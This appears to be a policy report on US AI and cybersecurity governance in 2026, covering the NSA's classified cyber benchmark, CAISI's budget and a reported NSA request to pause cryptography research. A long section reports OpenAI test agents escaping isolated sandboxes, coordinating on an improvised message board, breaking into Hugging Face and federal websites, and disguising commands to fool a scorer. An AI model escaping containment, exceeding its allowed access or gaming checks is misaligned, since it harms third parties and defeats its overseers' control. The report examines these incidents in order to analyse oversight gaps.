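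Much of the system had depended on Wiles. She directed the departments working on AI policy for eight months, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*, which describes her as the former chief of staff. Trump had told the Super Intelligence Force to report to him and Wiles. An arrangement that depends on one person's influence can work well, but her successor does not automatically inherit that influence.

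### What the dispute cost

The delay in the spring was fairly short. Trump signed his order eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, which is fast for a government, and twelve days after May 21, when he could have signed it. Axios reported that his trip to Beijing was also holding up a decision. Developers still moved faster than the government. In the week after the signing, Anthropic released a public version of Mythos with extra safeguards, more than seven weeks before the NSA's deadline to have its classified process ready.

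The longer delay is in settling who is responsible for what. If Clayton's report arrives on time, it will come almost ten months after Mythos, and any recommendations about agencies' powers will come later. Until then, the departments must rely on an order that covers only hacking and on officials who keep changing jobs.

Testing seems to have continued throughout, so the government may know as much about the newest models as it would have without the halt in publication. The public knows less, but it lost less information about American models than the headlines implied, because CAISI had never published most of its evaluations and its main public reports since September 2025 had been about Chinese models. Businesses mainly lost an independent check on Chinese developers' claims.

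The halt removed the chance that CAISI would start publishing more about American models just as they became much better at hacking. Families can compare cars using the federal government's published crash tests, but a hospital choosing between two AI models has to rely on the developers' own reports, private testers and whatever the British government decides to publish.

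## The NSA's classified test of cyber capability

The NSA set up its AI security center for a much smaller job than judging the most powerful models. General Paul Nakasone, then the agency's director, announced the center in September 2023 to "address threats and retain our nation's advantage in AI", according to The Blaze's *NSA to launch AI Security Center to oversee development and integration*. The center brought together AI security work from across the agency and became part of the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which works with private companies.

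At first the center's job was to protect AI systems from attackers. It covered national security systems (government networks for classified or military information) and the companies that supply the armed forces. NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, the center's page under its new name, says that foreign adversaries were testing ways to attack AI for military and economic advantage. The agency defines its task as keeping AI systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". An attacker might corrupt the data a model learns from, trick the model into a harmful action or get it to reveal secrets.

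In October 2024, Biden used NSM-25 to give the center a second task, testing whether models could help attackers. Trump expanded both tasks in June 2026. In NSPM-11, he told the NSA to work through the center to help industry secure its data centers and models, and in Executive Order 14409, he had the agency's director decide which models are unusually capable at hacking. The order does not mention the center, so it is unclear how much of the testing the center's staff do.

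### What the order provides

Trump gave the job of building the test to the Treasury secretary, the defense secretary acting through the NSA's director, and the homeland security secretary acting through CISA's director. They had 60 days, until August 1, to create a "classified benchmarking process" for cyber capability. The three departments also had to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They had to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST's director, and several White House officials.

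The NSA's director makes the final decision on whether a particular model is covered, and must first consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and others in the Defense Department. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, can comment on how the test works, but the director doesn't have to consult it on this decision.

Developers may not learn how their models performed, because officials share the assessments only "as appropriate". The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office treats whether to share them as the NSA director's choice.

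The order also called for a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model in development is covered, give the government access to a covered model, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" that will get the model early. The partners might include banks or power companies that need time to find and fix flaws in their own software.

The government has access to the model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to these partners. The text in the Federal Register sets no date for public release, though news reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release. If the partners had the model for a month before the public did, the government could have had it for two months.

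Section 3(c) is a promise to industry that nothing in section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But it limits only what officials can do under section 3. It doesn't limit Commerce's power over exports, which comes from Congress.

Ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce used that power to tell Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department apparently acted because another company had warned it about a loophole in the models' safeguards, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The classified test did not exist then, but it does now, and the order does not prevent Commerce from using a result to justify a future restriction.

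### Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws

The order also created a clearinghouse for flaws in ordinary software, rather than for the models that find them. When several companies scan the same program with AI, they may report the same flaw several times, along with others that aren't real. The program's maintainers, who may be a handful of volunteers, then have to work out which reports matter.

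The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the scanning, confirm that flaws are real, decide which to fix first and help distribute the repairs. Treasury leads it in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director, and AI companies and infrastructure operators take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse can handle a flaw whether or not a covered model found it.

Treasury is a surprising choice. It knows a good deal about bank security, but the Brennan Center doubts that it has the expertise to lead the government's response to AI risks more generally. According to the Congressional Research Service, the department did not specifically request money for the clearinghouse in the 2027 budget. The service also warned that gathering sensitive information about models and cyber threats in federal systems could attract attackers. A list of confirmed but unrepaired flaws would be especially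 valuable to a foreign spy agency.

### One model's path through the process

Suppose an American company has almost finished a closed model, one that customers can use but not download, and its engineers notice that the model can break into a practice network with little help. Lawyers writing on the legal site Mondaq advise such a company to assess whether its model is likely to be covered, how taking part would affect its schedule, and who would receive the information it shares. Whether the model is covered is hard to judge when the threshold is secret, so the company's best option may be to ask.

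| Stage | What happens | Can the company decline? |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | The company asks officials whether the unfinished model is covered | Yes |
| Testing and labeling | The NSA's director decides whether the model is above the threshold | It can refuse to supply an unreleased model, but it cannot refuse the label |
| Government access | Officials examine the covered model for up to 30 days | Yes |
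| Choosing partners | The company and officials agree on who gets the model early | Yes |
| Release | The company releases the model to partners, then to customers | It needs no permission under the order, but Commerce can restrict exports |

Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected to the second stage on the day Trump signed the order. "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label," he wrote in a post that Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) quotes. His objection applies to any model the NSA can get hold of, including every model on the market, but less to unreleased models, because the agency would normally need the company's help to test them.

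The label does not by itself impose any duty on the company, and it might bring in business, because the order also has Trump telling CISA to help federal agencies, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to security tools, including covered models where appropriate. But a company with a covered model would find it harder to skip the third stage, since after any serious attack it would have to explain why it had not let the government examine the model.

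The order does not specify what happens if the testers find something alarming on day 29 or haven't finished by day 30. The Brennan Center concluded that the company could apparently release the model anyway but might face legal and financial retaliation. In practice the company would probably wait, particularly after what happened to Anthropic.

### The framework completed in August

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to a White House official, the departments finished the framework by their deadline. Officials went over it with companies at the White House on August 4. The officials did not plan to publish it, according to three people familiar with the discussions cited in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026), so most of what is known about it comes from leaks.

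*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and present a national security risk, but does not clearly define either condition. Companies should submit a model as close to launch as possible. Officials from several agencies review the model, which stays in a high-security environment that logs all access in detail. The company's own employees may have limited access during that time.

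Some of these terms could have drawbacks. David Sacks called the 30-day limit "a game changer" because companies could take part without delaying their releases. Avoiding delays would be harder if their engineers couldn't work freely on the model for a month. Testing a nearly finished model makes the result more relevant to what customers will get, but leaves less time to fix a serious problem.

The framework excludes open-weight models, although Trump's order did not. The exclusion makes little difference for Chinese developers, who were unlikely to volunteer for an NSA test, but it matters more for American ones. A developer cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it, so a test before release is the last chance to keep a dangerous one from spreading. On the day officials told developers about the exclusion, Cairncross said he wanted American open-source AI to be the preferred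 choice of "planet Earth", according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026).

It is also unclear which companies have joined. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia as participants, and Nolan reported that the companies at the meeting had agreed to the arrangement. But according to CADE Project's *White House finalises voluntary AI hacking tests for frontier models*, the White House had not confirmed which companies would participate or whether any had agreed to submit a model.

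The government was already examining some models informally. It worked closely with OpenAI before the company released GPT-5.6 on July 9, and Google said on July 21 that it had given officials early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

On August 27 the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference, "We want access to all the models." He did not name the companies the agency was talking to or say whether any had given it an unreleased model. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) notes that "access" could mean using a model as an ordinary customer, running a copy on a government computer, or testing it for security. Kosiba may well have meant the agency's own use, since in NSPM-11 Trump had told the security agencies to get the most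 advanced models to their staff without delay.

### One official, a secret standard

Critics with opposing views of regulation dislike the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter federal rules, complained that a rulebook does not work if only tech companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who wants lighter rules, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Smaller developers told Nolan they feared customers would prefer "government-approved" models from the large companies that had taken part.

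The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects more specifically that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the process has the job of catching mistakes. If the director wrongly labels a model as covered, the developer may find out and complain, but a dangerous model that falls just below a badly chosen threshold goes to market without the review, and outsiders have no way of knowing. The federation wants independent assessors to check the standards.

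The order partly addresses this by requiring the director to consult other officials and build the benchmark with Treasury and CISA. But these officials all work for the president, and the order lets none of them overrule the director. Labeling a model by mistake has limited legal effect because the developer can still decline to take part, but that is less reassuring about models the director fails to label.

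Officials have good reasons to keep the test itself secret. Published questions can end up in a model's training data, and foreign intelligence services could learn from a published threshold what kind of attack the NSA considers difficult. Those reasons do not apply to the rest of the framework. Without revealing any test questions, officials could publish how they choose trusted partners, what "state-of-the-art" means, what happens on day 30 and which models have completed the process. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that customers cannot learn which tests officials ran, what counted as passing or how one model compares with another.

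Cairncross defended an informal approach at the August conference. He said regulation would strangle innovation and be out of date within 48 hours, and that the government and companies needed a "flexible, adaptable structure" for exchanging information. His concern about speed is reasonable, since developers were regularly releasing models with hacking abilities like those of Mythos by then. But officials could still publish a flexible framework and revise it monthly.

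### Attack and defense in one agency

The NSA protects military and classified networks and breaks into foreign ones. To break in, it sometimes needs software flaws that the maker does not know about. If the agency reports a flaw, everyone who uses the software becomes safer, including the foreign government it wants to spy on.

The best-known example of what can go wrong is EternalBlue, a tool for breaking into Windows computers that the NSA had kept secret for years. Someone stole it and put it online in April 2017. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, but many organizations had not installed it. In May, attackers used the tool in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals and computers in many other countries.

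The government has a procedure for deciding whether to report a software flaw or keep it secret. Several departments take part, and the NSA provides the secretariat. The White House's 2017 rules for the procedure allow exceptions where a nondisclosure agreement restricts the government, and Executive Order 14409 provides for such agreements with developers. It is unclear which rules would apply if NSA staff used an unreleased model to find a flaw in a third company's software during the 30 days.

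Officials told The New York Times that the NSA was experimenting with Mythos both to test the defenses of US military networks and to see how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones, according to Defense One. The NSA's director therefore judges tools that the agency also wants to use. A low threshold would bring more models to the agency early, and a long delay before defenders got them would leave more flaws for it to exploit. There is no public evidence that either consideration has influenced a decision, but such evidence would be unlikely to emerge because the benchmark is secret.

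People who break into networks are the best judges of whether a model makes break-ins easier. For advanced hacking, the NSA is probably close to being the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test top models properly. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, makes that claim about testing in general, which is too strong given CAISI's work and the Energy laboratories' nuclear expertise. Kosiba added that people at the agency would "double-, triple-check" that its use of AI complied with the law. That assurance addresses illegal surveillance but not keeping a flaw secret, which is usually legal.

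A better reply is that secret flaws may be losing their value. A flaw that only the NSA could find might stay secret for years. But if a company's model can find it this month, a Chinese model may find it by next year, which would expose American networks. The NSA then has more reason to get the flaw repaired quickly. Some conflict remains, because even a few months of access to an adversary's network can be worth a lot to a spy agency.

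### The request to pause cryptography research

The NSA's influence goes beyond what the order provides. On December 3, 2026, The New York Times reported that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret, and to confine any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency. The Times relied on unnamed sources, and neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed or denied the request by the next day, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

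VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told both the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

On December 2 the government had made part of this public, though not very clearly. The NSA warned of "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", but in a joint statement the same day, it and two other federal bodies reported no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two.

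Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) responded with a joint statement on December 5. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

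The statement does not mention a request or announce a pause. It cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, which reads like a polite refusal of at least a long pause. But the companies had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods. They had also consulted the government closely "on what to disclose and when", so the NSA may have obtained much of what it wanted without a formal pause.

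On December 8 the NSA pushed back against the reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). But the agency did not say whether it had made the request, according to *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

Executive Order 14409 gives the NSA no power to stop research, and the agency cannot impose export controls. Parts of it temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during Commerce's dispute with Anthropic. But companies know that the NSA belongs to a department that is a major customer and had already blacklisted one of them. They may also have thought the request was reasonable, since a method for breaking widely used encryption could do enormous damage if someone stole it.

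The NSA has relied on voluntary restraint before. When university researchers began publishing important work on cryptography in the 1970s, the agency worried that foreign governments would learn from it. In 1981 a study group formed at the agency's urging recommended that researchers voluntarily send the NSA their papers before publication. Academics who disliked the arrangement could continue their work elsewhere, but a company whose models need billions of dollars' worth of chips in American data centers has fewer options.

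The reported terms are awkward because the NSA both breaks codes and helps defend against codebreaking. A small team working closely with the agency would give the government's codebreakers an early look at new ways to break codes. But the NSA has also publicly urged organizations to move to post-quantum encryption, which will eventually make many foreign messages harder for it to read. There it seems to have put defense first, at least in public.

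VandeHei also reports that the NSA occasionally slows unreleased models, "like a secret regulatory regime", and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He does not name the models, and he approves of the government's caution. If he is right, the promise in section 3(c) means less in practice than its wording suggests. A developer could challenge a license refusal in court, but if it receives a private request, it can only comply or risk the consequences of refusing, and Congress may never learn of the request.

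## When AI agents broke out of tests: who in government was responsible

The NSA's classified test applies to models that a developer is preparing to release. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal tests broke into another company's computers. OpenAI had never meant to release the model that did most of the damage.

To measure how well its models could hack, OpenAI reduced their safeguards and gave them problems from a benchmark called ExploitGym, on isolated computers with no direct internet access. The agents got onto the internet anyway. From July 10 they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Over the next few days they ran commands on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents also attacked OpenAI's own network, and by July 19 they had full control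 of a research cluster.

OpenAI invited staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI (2026) had said in July that the agents were after the test's answers. The investigators concluded that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. Many of the agents recognized that the attack was out of bounds but took part anyway.

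OpenAI did not learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face until about a week later. One of its teams had noticed message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not understand what was going on. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a worried customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on July 20 and said so publicly on July 21.

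In September it emerged that OpenAI agents had also been active on federal websites. DiMolfetta (2026), in *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*, reported on three of the agencies concerned. The data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was already public, according to Reuters' *OpenAI’s models accessed public US Census, SEC data, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Elliott and Huo (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI agents probed federal websites without the company's knowledge*, reported that the agents had gained access to the sites in unauthorized ways, but that the agencies denied any exposure of private data.

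The Education Department episode is more troubling because apparently nobody had given these agents a hacking task. On June 17, agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a department website, including a crude, unsuccessful attempt to get around its database's filters. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, matched the requests to a research benchmark question about school counselors and harassment.

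Other developers had the same problem as OpenAI. Anthropic described four break-ins by its Claude models in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed similar break-ins by their models.

### What each federal body could do, and what it did

| Body | Powers relevant to the incidents | Publicly known response |
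|---|---|---|
| CISA | Can order civilian agencies to secure their networks; can advise companies | Issued voluntary guidance on AI agents before the incidents; no later order is public |
| FBI and Justice Department | Can investigate and prosecute computer crimes | Hugging Face reported the attack by July 16; no charges are public |
| CAISI | Can test models if the developer agrees | No public findings |
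| NSA | Protects military and classified networks; runs the voluntary test of hacking ability | Helped finish the test's framework by early August; no public role in investigating the incidents |
| White House | Can direct the agencies and, under some statutes, demand information from companies | Science adviser briefed in July; voluntary accord with companies on September 29 |

CISA's strongest power covers only federal agencies, so it could not help Hugging Face. CISA had recommended that organizations limit the access they give AI agents, especially to sensitive data and critical systems. That is sensible advice for a company installing an agent, but Hugging Face had not installed the agents involved.

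CISA has authority over the security of civilian agencies' websites, but there is no public sign that anyone in government recognized the June attempt on the Education Department before Cable and colleagues told the department on September 25. The agents sent their requests through a Portuguese web archive, which may have hidden where they came from, and the department said it had seen no effect on its services. In August, former officials and security specialists were still warning about what might happen if a stray agent got into federal networks, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026). They worried about old systems and contractors whose staff work on both government and commercial networks. One executive put the odds of a federal incident like Hugging Face's at seven in ten.

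The FBI was better placed to find out what had happened, because prosecutors can obtain subpoenas and search warrants. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions a report to law enforcement, and PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* names the FBI. The complaint concerned an unknown attacker, and OpenAI noticed the hacking only after it was made, according to Reuters' sources cited in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). When OpenAI came forward, The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw the complaint. It is also unclear whether the FBI is still investigating.

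CAISI could have asked OpenAI for access to the models, and may have done so. It was not publishing reports on American models at the time, so outsiders would not know. But its agreements are mainly for examining models before their release to customers, and the main model in the attack was an internal research prototype.

The lack of warning is harder to explain for the second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because federal officials had worked closely with OpenAI before the company released GPT-5.6 on July 9, the day after the agents started their message board. Whatever those officials learned about its abilities evidently did not lead anyone to expect what the agents did. But a test of what one model can do will not necessarily show what hundreds of copies will do when they find each other. OpenAI had also reduced safeguards for its own test that the released version had.

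The NSA's test has the same limitation. OpenAI was testing its models in isolation because it already knew they were good at hacking. The NSA and its partners completed the framework about two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, too late to have helped, and the framework reportedly covers models close to launch.

The White House had more influence than its formal powers suggest. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reported on July 28 that OpenAI was seeking government approval to release its most powerful model. No law required that approval, but a company that wants the government's goodwill will usually answer officials' questions. Officials' requests in return are not public. Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment* reported the known response, which was that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser,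 had a briefing and was monitoring the situation.

### Watching, reporting and stopping

No federal official has the job of watching what an unreleased model does inside the company that built it. Under Biden's 2023 order, Commerce would have learned about some of these models, because the order covered training runs whether or not the developer planned a release. But the department's proposed rule called for quarterly reports, and the agents took three days to get from stolen credentials to wide control of Hugging Face's servers.

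Federal law also does not require a developer to report that it has lost control of a model. Existing reporting duties fall mostly on the victims of break-ins. Defense contractors must report attacks that affect military information, and a 2022 law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents to CISA within 72 hours. CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for the rule that puts that law into effect. One of these duties might apply to a developer if its agents damaged its own systems, but no federal law requires it to tell the government simply because its agents attacked someone else.

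Nobody in the federal government except a judge could have ordered OpenAI to stop the test, either. Commerce's export controls do not cover a model that an American company runs for its own American staff. A judge could have issued an injunction, but only if someone had found out about the test and sued.

Of these gaps, the lack of a reporting duty probably mattered most. OpenAI began stopping its ExploitGym runs on July 19, the day its monitoring raised the alarm, and later locked away the prototype and delayed other training, so a federal order to stop would have added little by then. But one of its teams had seen the first signs about seven weeks earlier. A duty to report might have brought that team's observation to people who could connect it with the later security problem. It might also have produced many trivial reports, since developers see minor cheating by models all the time,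 so a reportable event would need to be defined carefully.

California comes closest to having such a duty. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models.

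This law may not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls also counts, but only outside a test designed to provoke that behavior, and only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI designed its test to provoke hacking, not deception. The agents disguised some of their commands in roughly 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, but they were trying to fool an automated scorer. In the reasoning the investigators saw, the agents never aimed to fool people. Lawyers could argue either way about whether this counts. The law exempts the reports from public records requests, so outsiders cannot easily check whether OpenAI filed one.

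The state office receives these documents but cannot enter a laboratory or halt a test. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is a small sum for OpenAI. New York's RAISE Act will add a 72-hour reporting deadline starting in January 2027.

No government body has to investigate the causes, either. METR has called for independent inquiries into such incidents, including whether particular training runs taught a model to misbehave and whether the developer's fixes would work. A full inquiry could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The investigators at OpenAI had six days on its premises and mostly studied one week of events. They took no payment and received more than a thousand transcripts, but did not examine how the company responded. OpenAI could remove any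 non-public information from their report, though they said it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. The law did not require OpenAI to be this open, and a less cooperative developer could refuse all of it.

### The accord of September 29

The administration responded with a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed on September 29. Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

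The accord makes each company responsible for the safety of its own technology and commits it to four layers of controls (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Signs ‘Super Intelligence’ Executive Order, Industry Accord*). The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment. A separate internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes what it finds. An outside auditor assesses the safeguards, and an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the company deals with problems.

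In some ways this addresses the July incident better than any federal directive did. The monitoring covers training as well as released models, and one of its stated aims is to keep models from hacking or getting into systems in unintended ways. But OpenAI already had several of these layers in July, including security monitoring, which raised the alarm too late, and a board-level Safety and Security Committee, which it briefed afterward. The outside auditor is the most useful addition, if the audits happen before something goes wrong. An auditor might have found the weakness in June by asking what happens when a researcher sees an agent break the rules.

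The accord's weakness is that, as Edwards describes it, the reports go to the company's own board. By November the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies, according to ABC News. If an auditor finds a serious problem and the board does nothing, it is unclear who in government would hear of it. The promises may still have some legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives the public about its practices, but the commission would need to know that the company had broken its word. The Super Intelligence Force that Trump announced five days later could take on the monitoring, but nobody has publicly given it that job.

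### Who acted instead

State officials moved faster than most of the federal government. By August 4, fifteen state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve its records of the breach (Stan 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company to find out whether its safety controls had violated the state's consumer protection laws (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). On November 16, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times).

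In Congress, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing on July 31. They wrote that they were concerned that the company had failed to detect the attack in real time (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an inquiry in September and demanded internal communications by October 1. He complained that OpenAI had given the outside investigators too little information and asked its chief executive, "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, two House members had proposed a bill under which Commerce would accredit outside auditors (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*).

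The European Commission has clearer authority over the companies than any US department. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in Europe and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, and Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as that month. However, The Next Web noted that the EU's AI Act exempts some research, and that some lawyers argue internal tests like these fall outside the law. Europe may therefore have a gap similar to the one in the US.

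Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy organization, and other nonprofits also went to court, suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on November 12, according to Claims Journal. They want the court to use California's law on unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced models. That is a large request to make of a state judge, and an unusual way to reach a national decision about AI.

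### Whether existing law is enough

These events could be seen as the existing system working. Breaking into computers is already a crime, and careless companies already have to pay for harm they cause, so developers have good reason to contain their agents without a new regulator. Most of the specialists Nextgov/FCW interviewed thought existing security methods still applied, because the agents had used familiar techniques such as stealing credentials. OpenAI responded to the pressure by tightening its controls and publishing a long account of its mistakes, after several states had begun asking questions.

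Criminal law fits these facts badly, however. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorization. Even its provisions on accidental damage require intentional access. The agents intended to break in, to the extent that an agent can intend anything, but a prosecutor cannot charge an agent. OpenAI's staff told their models to hack a practice target and, on the evidence so far, did not know the models were attacking Hugging Face. Proof that managers knew the agents were getting out and let the runs continue could change this, which makes the late May observation important.

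The same statute lets victims sue, but it excludes claims for the negligent design of software, and OpenAI could argue that the exclusion covers a badly trained agent. Hugging Face could bring an ordinary negligence claim and point to the signals OpenAI missed, but courts often refuse to award negligence damages for purely financial losses. Hugging Face has also shown little interest in suing. Its chief executive thanked OpenAI for its collaboration and said he believed there was no malicious intent. OpenAI gave the company special access to its models for defense, which may be worth more than winning a lawsuit to a business that depends on AI developers.

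A case over the federal websites would be even weaker. Courts have been reluctant to treat collecting public data from an open website as a break-in, and the one known attempt to hack the federal sites failed.

Liability also depends on the victim finding out. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not disclose for weeks that agents had used the wiki as a message board. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports that independent researchers then found traces of agents on at least 12 more sites. One was a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, where agents had made close to 30 edits. Other agents had used access keys that people had left exposed online to get public crime statistics from an FBI site. A teacher with a defaced wiki is unlikely to sue OpenAI and has no practical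 way to learn which company's agents did it.

Existing law is probably adequate for small, visible harms with a willing plaintiff. It is much weaker against catastrophic frontier risk, because a developer whose agents shut down a regional power grid could not pay for all the damage, and the threat of bankruptcy is no stronger a deterrent when the harm is ten times larger. The lawsuits may still produce information that no federal body has provided, since California can use its case to demand evidence about what OpenAI's staff knew in May and June, a period the outside investigators hardly covered.

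## Staff, money and leadership

An agency would need capable staff to investigate incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, even if Congress gave it a clear duty to do so. CAISI's director resigned in July 2026, the same week OpenAI said its agents were responsible for the attack. At the time, CISA had no confirmed director and about 900 fewer employees than at the start of 2025.

| Body | Latest budget | Headcount | Recent change | Confirmed or permanent head? |
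|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | $10 million a year | Unknown; less than a third of its British counterpart's | Lost two directors between April and July 2026 | No; NIST's director is acting head |
| BIS | $235 million for 2026 | 585 funded positions in 2024; current headcount unknown | Has asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions for 2027 | Yes, as of July 2026: Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler |
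| CISA | About $2.9 billion in 2024; reduced since | 2,389, down from about 3,300 in January 2025 | Faces a proposed further cut while planning to hire 600 people | No; Nick Andersen has been acting director since February 2026 |
| NSA security center | Secret | Secret | New name; the NSA is reorganizing | Unclear; the last publicly listed chief was acting |

The budgets are for fiscal years, which end on September 30. The heads of BIS and CISA need Senate confirmation, but CAISI's director does not, so the administration could fill that post at any time.

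### CAISI's budget and directors

CAISI's $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's annual budget, according to ABC News. Transformer reports a smaller gap, of almost six to one, mainly because it counts a loan that raised CAISI's total to about $15 million in fiscal 2026. The loan covered only fiscal 2025 and 2026 and came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which usually helps agencies replace old computer systems. GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024) announced it along with a smaller award to the Energy Department for nuclear emergencies.

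The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants a larger CAISI, estimated that the center would need $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks in the AI Action Plan, or $26 million to run basic evaluations and skip many of the other tasks. Trump requested $27 million for fiscal 2027, but officials prepared that figure before Anthropic announced Mythos.

The think tank assumed each employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overhead. At that price, CAISI's $10 million would pay for 28 people and leave nothing for computers or outside experts. The $84 million estimate is close to the British institute's budget, but the think tank checked its figures against British staffing levels, so the similarity does not independently confirm the estimate. If the United States spent the same share of its government budget on testing as Britain does, CAISI would get $850 million.

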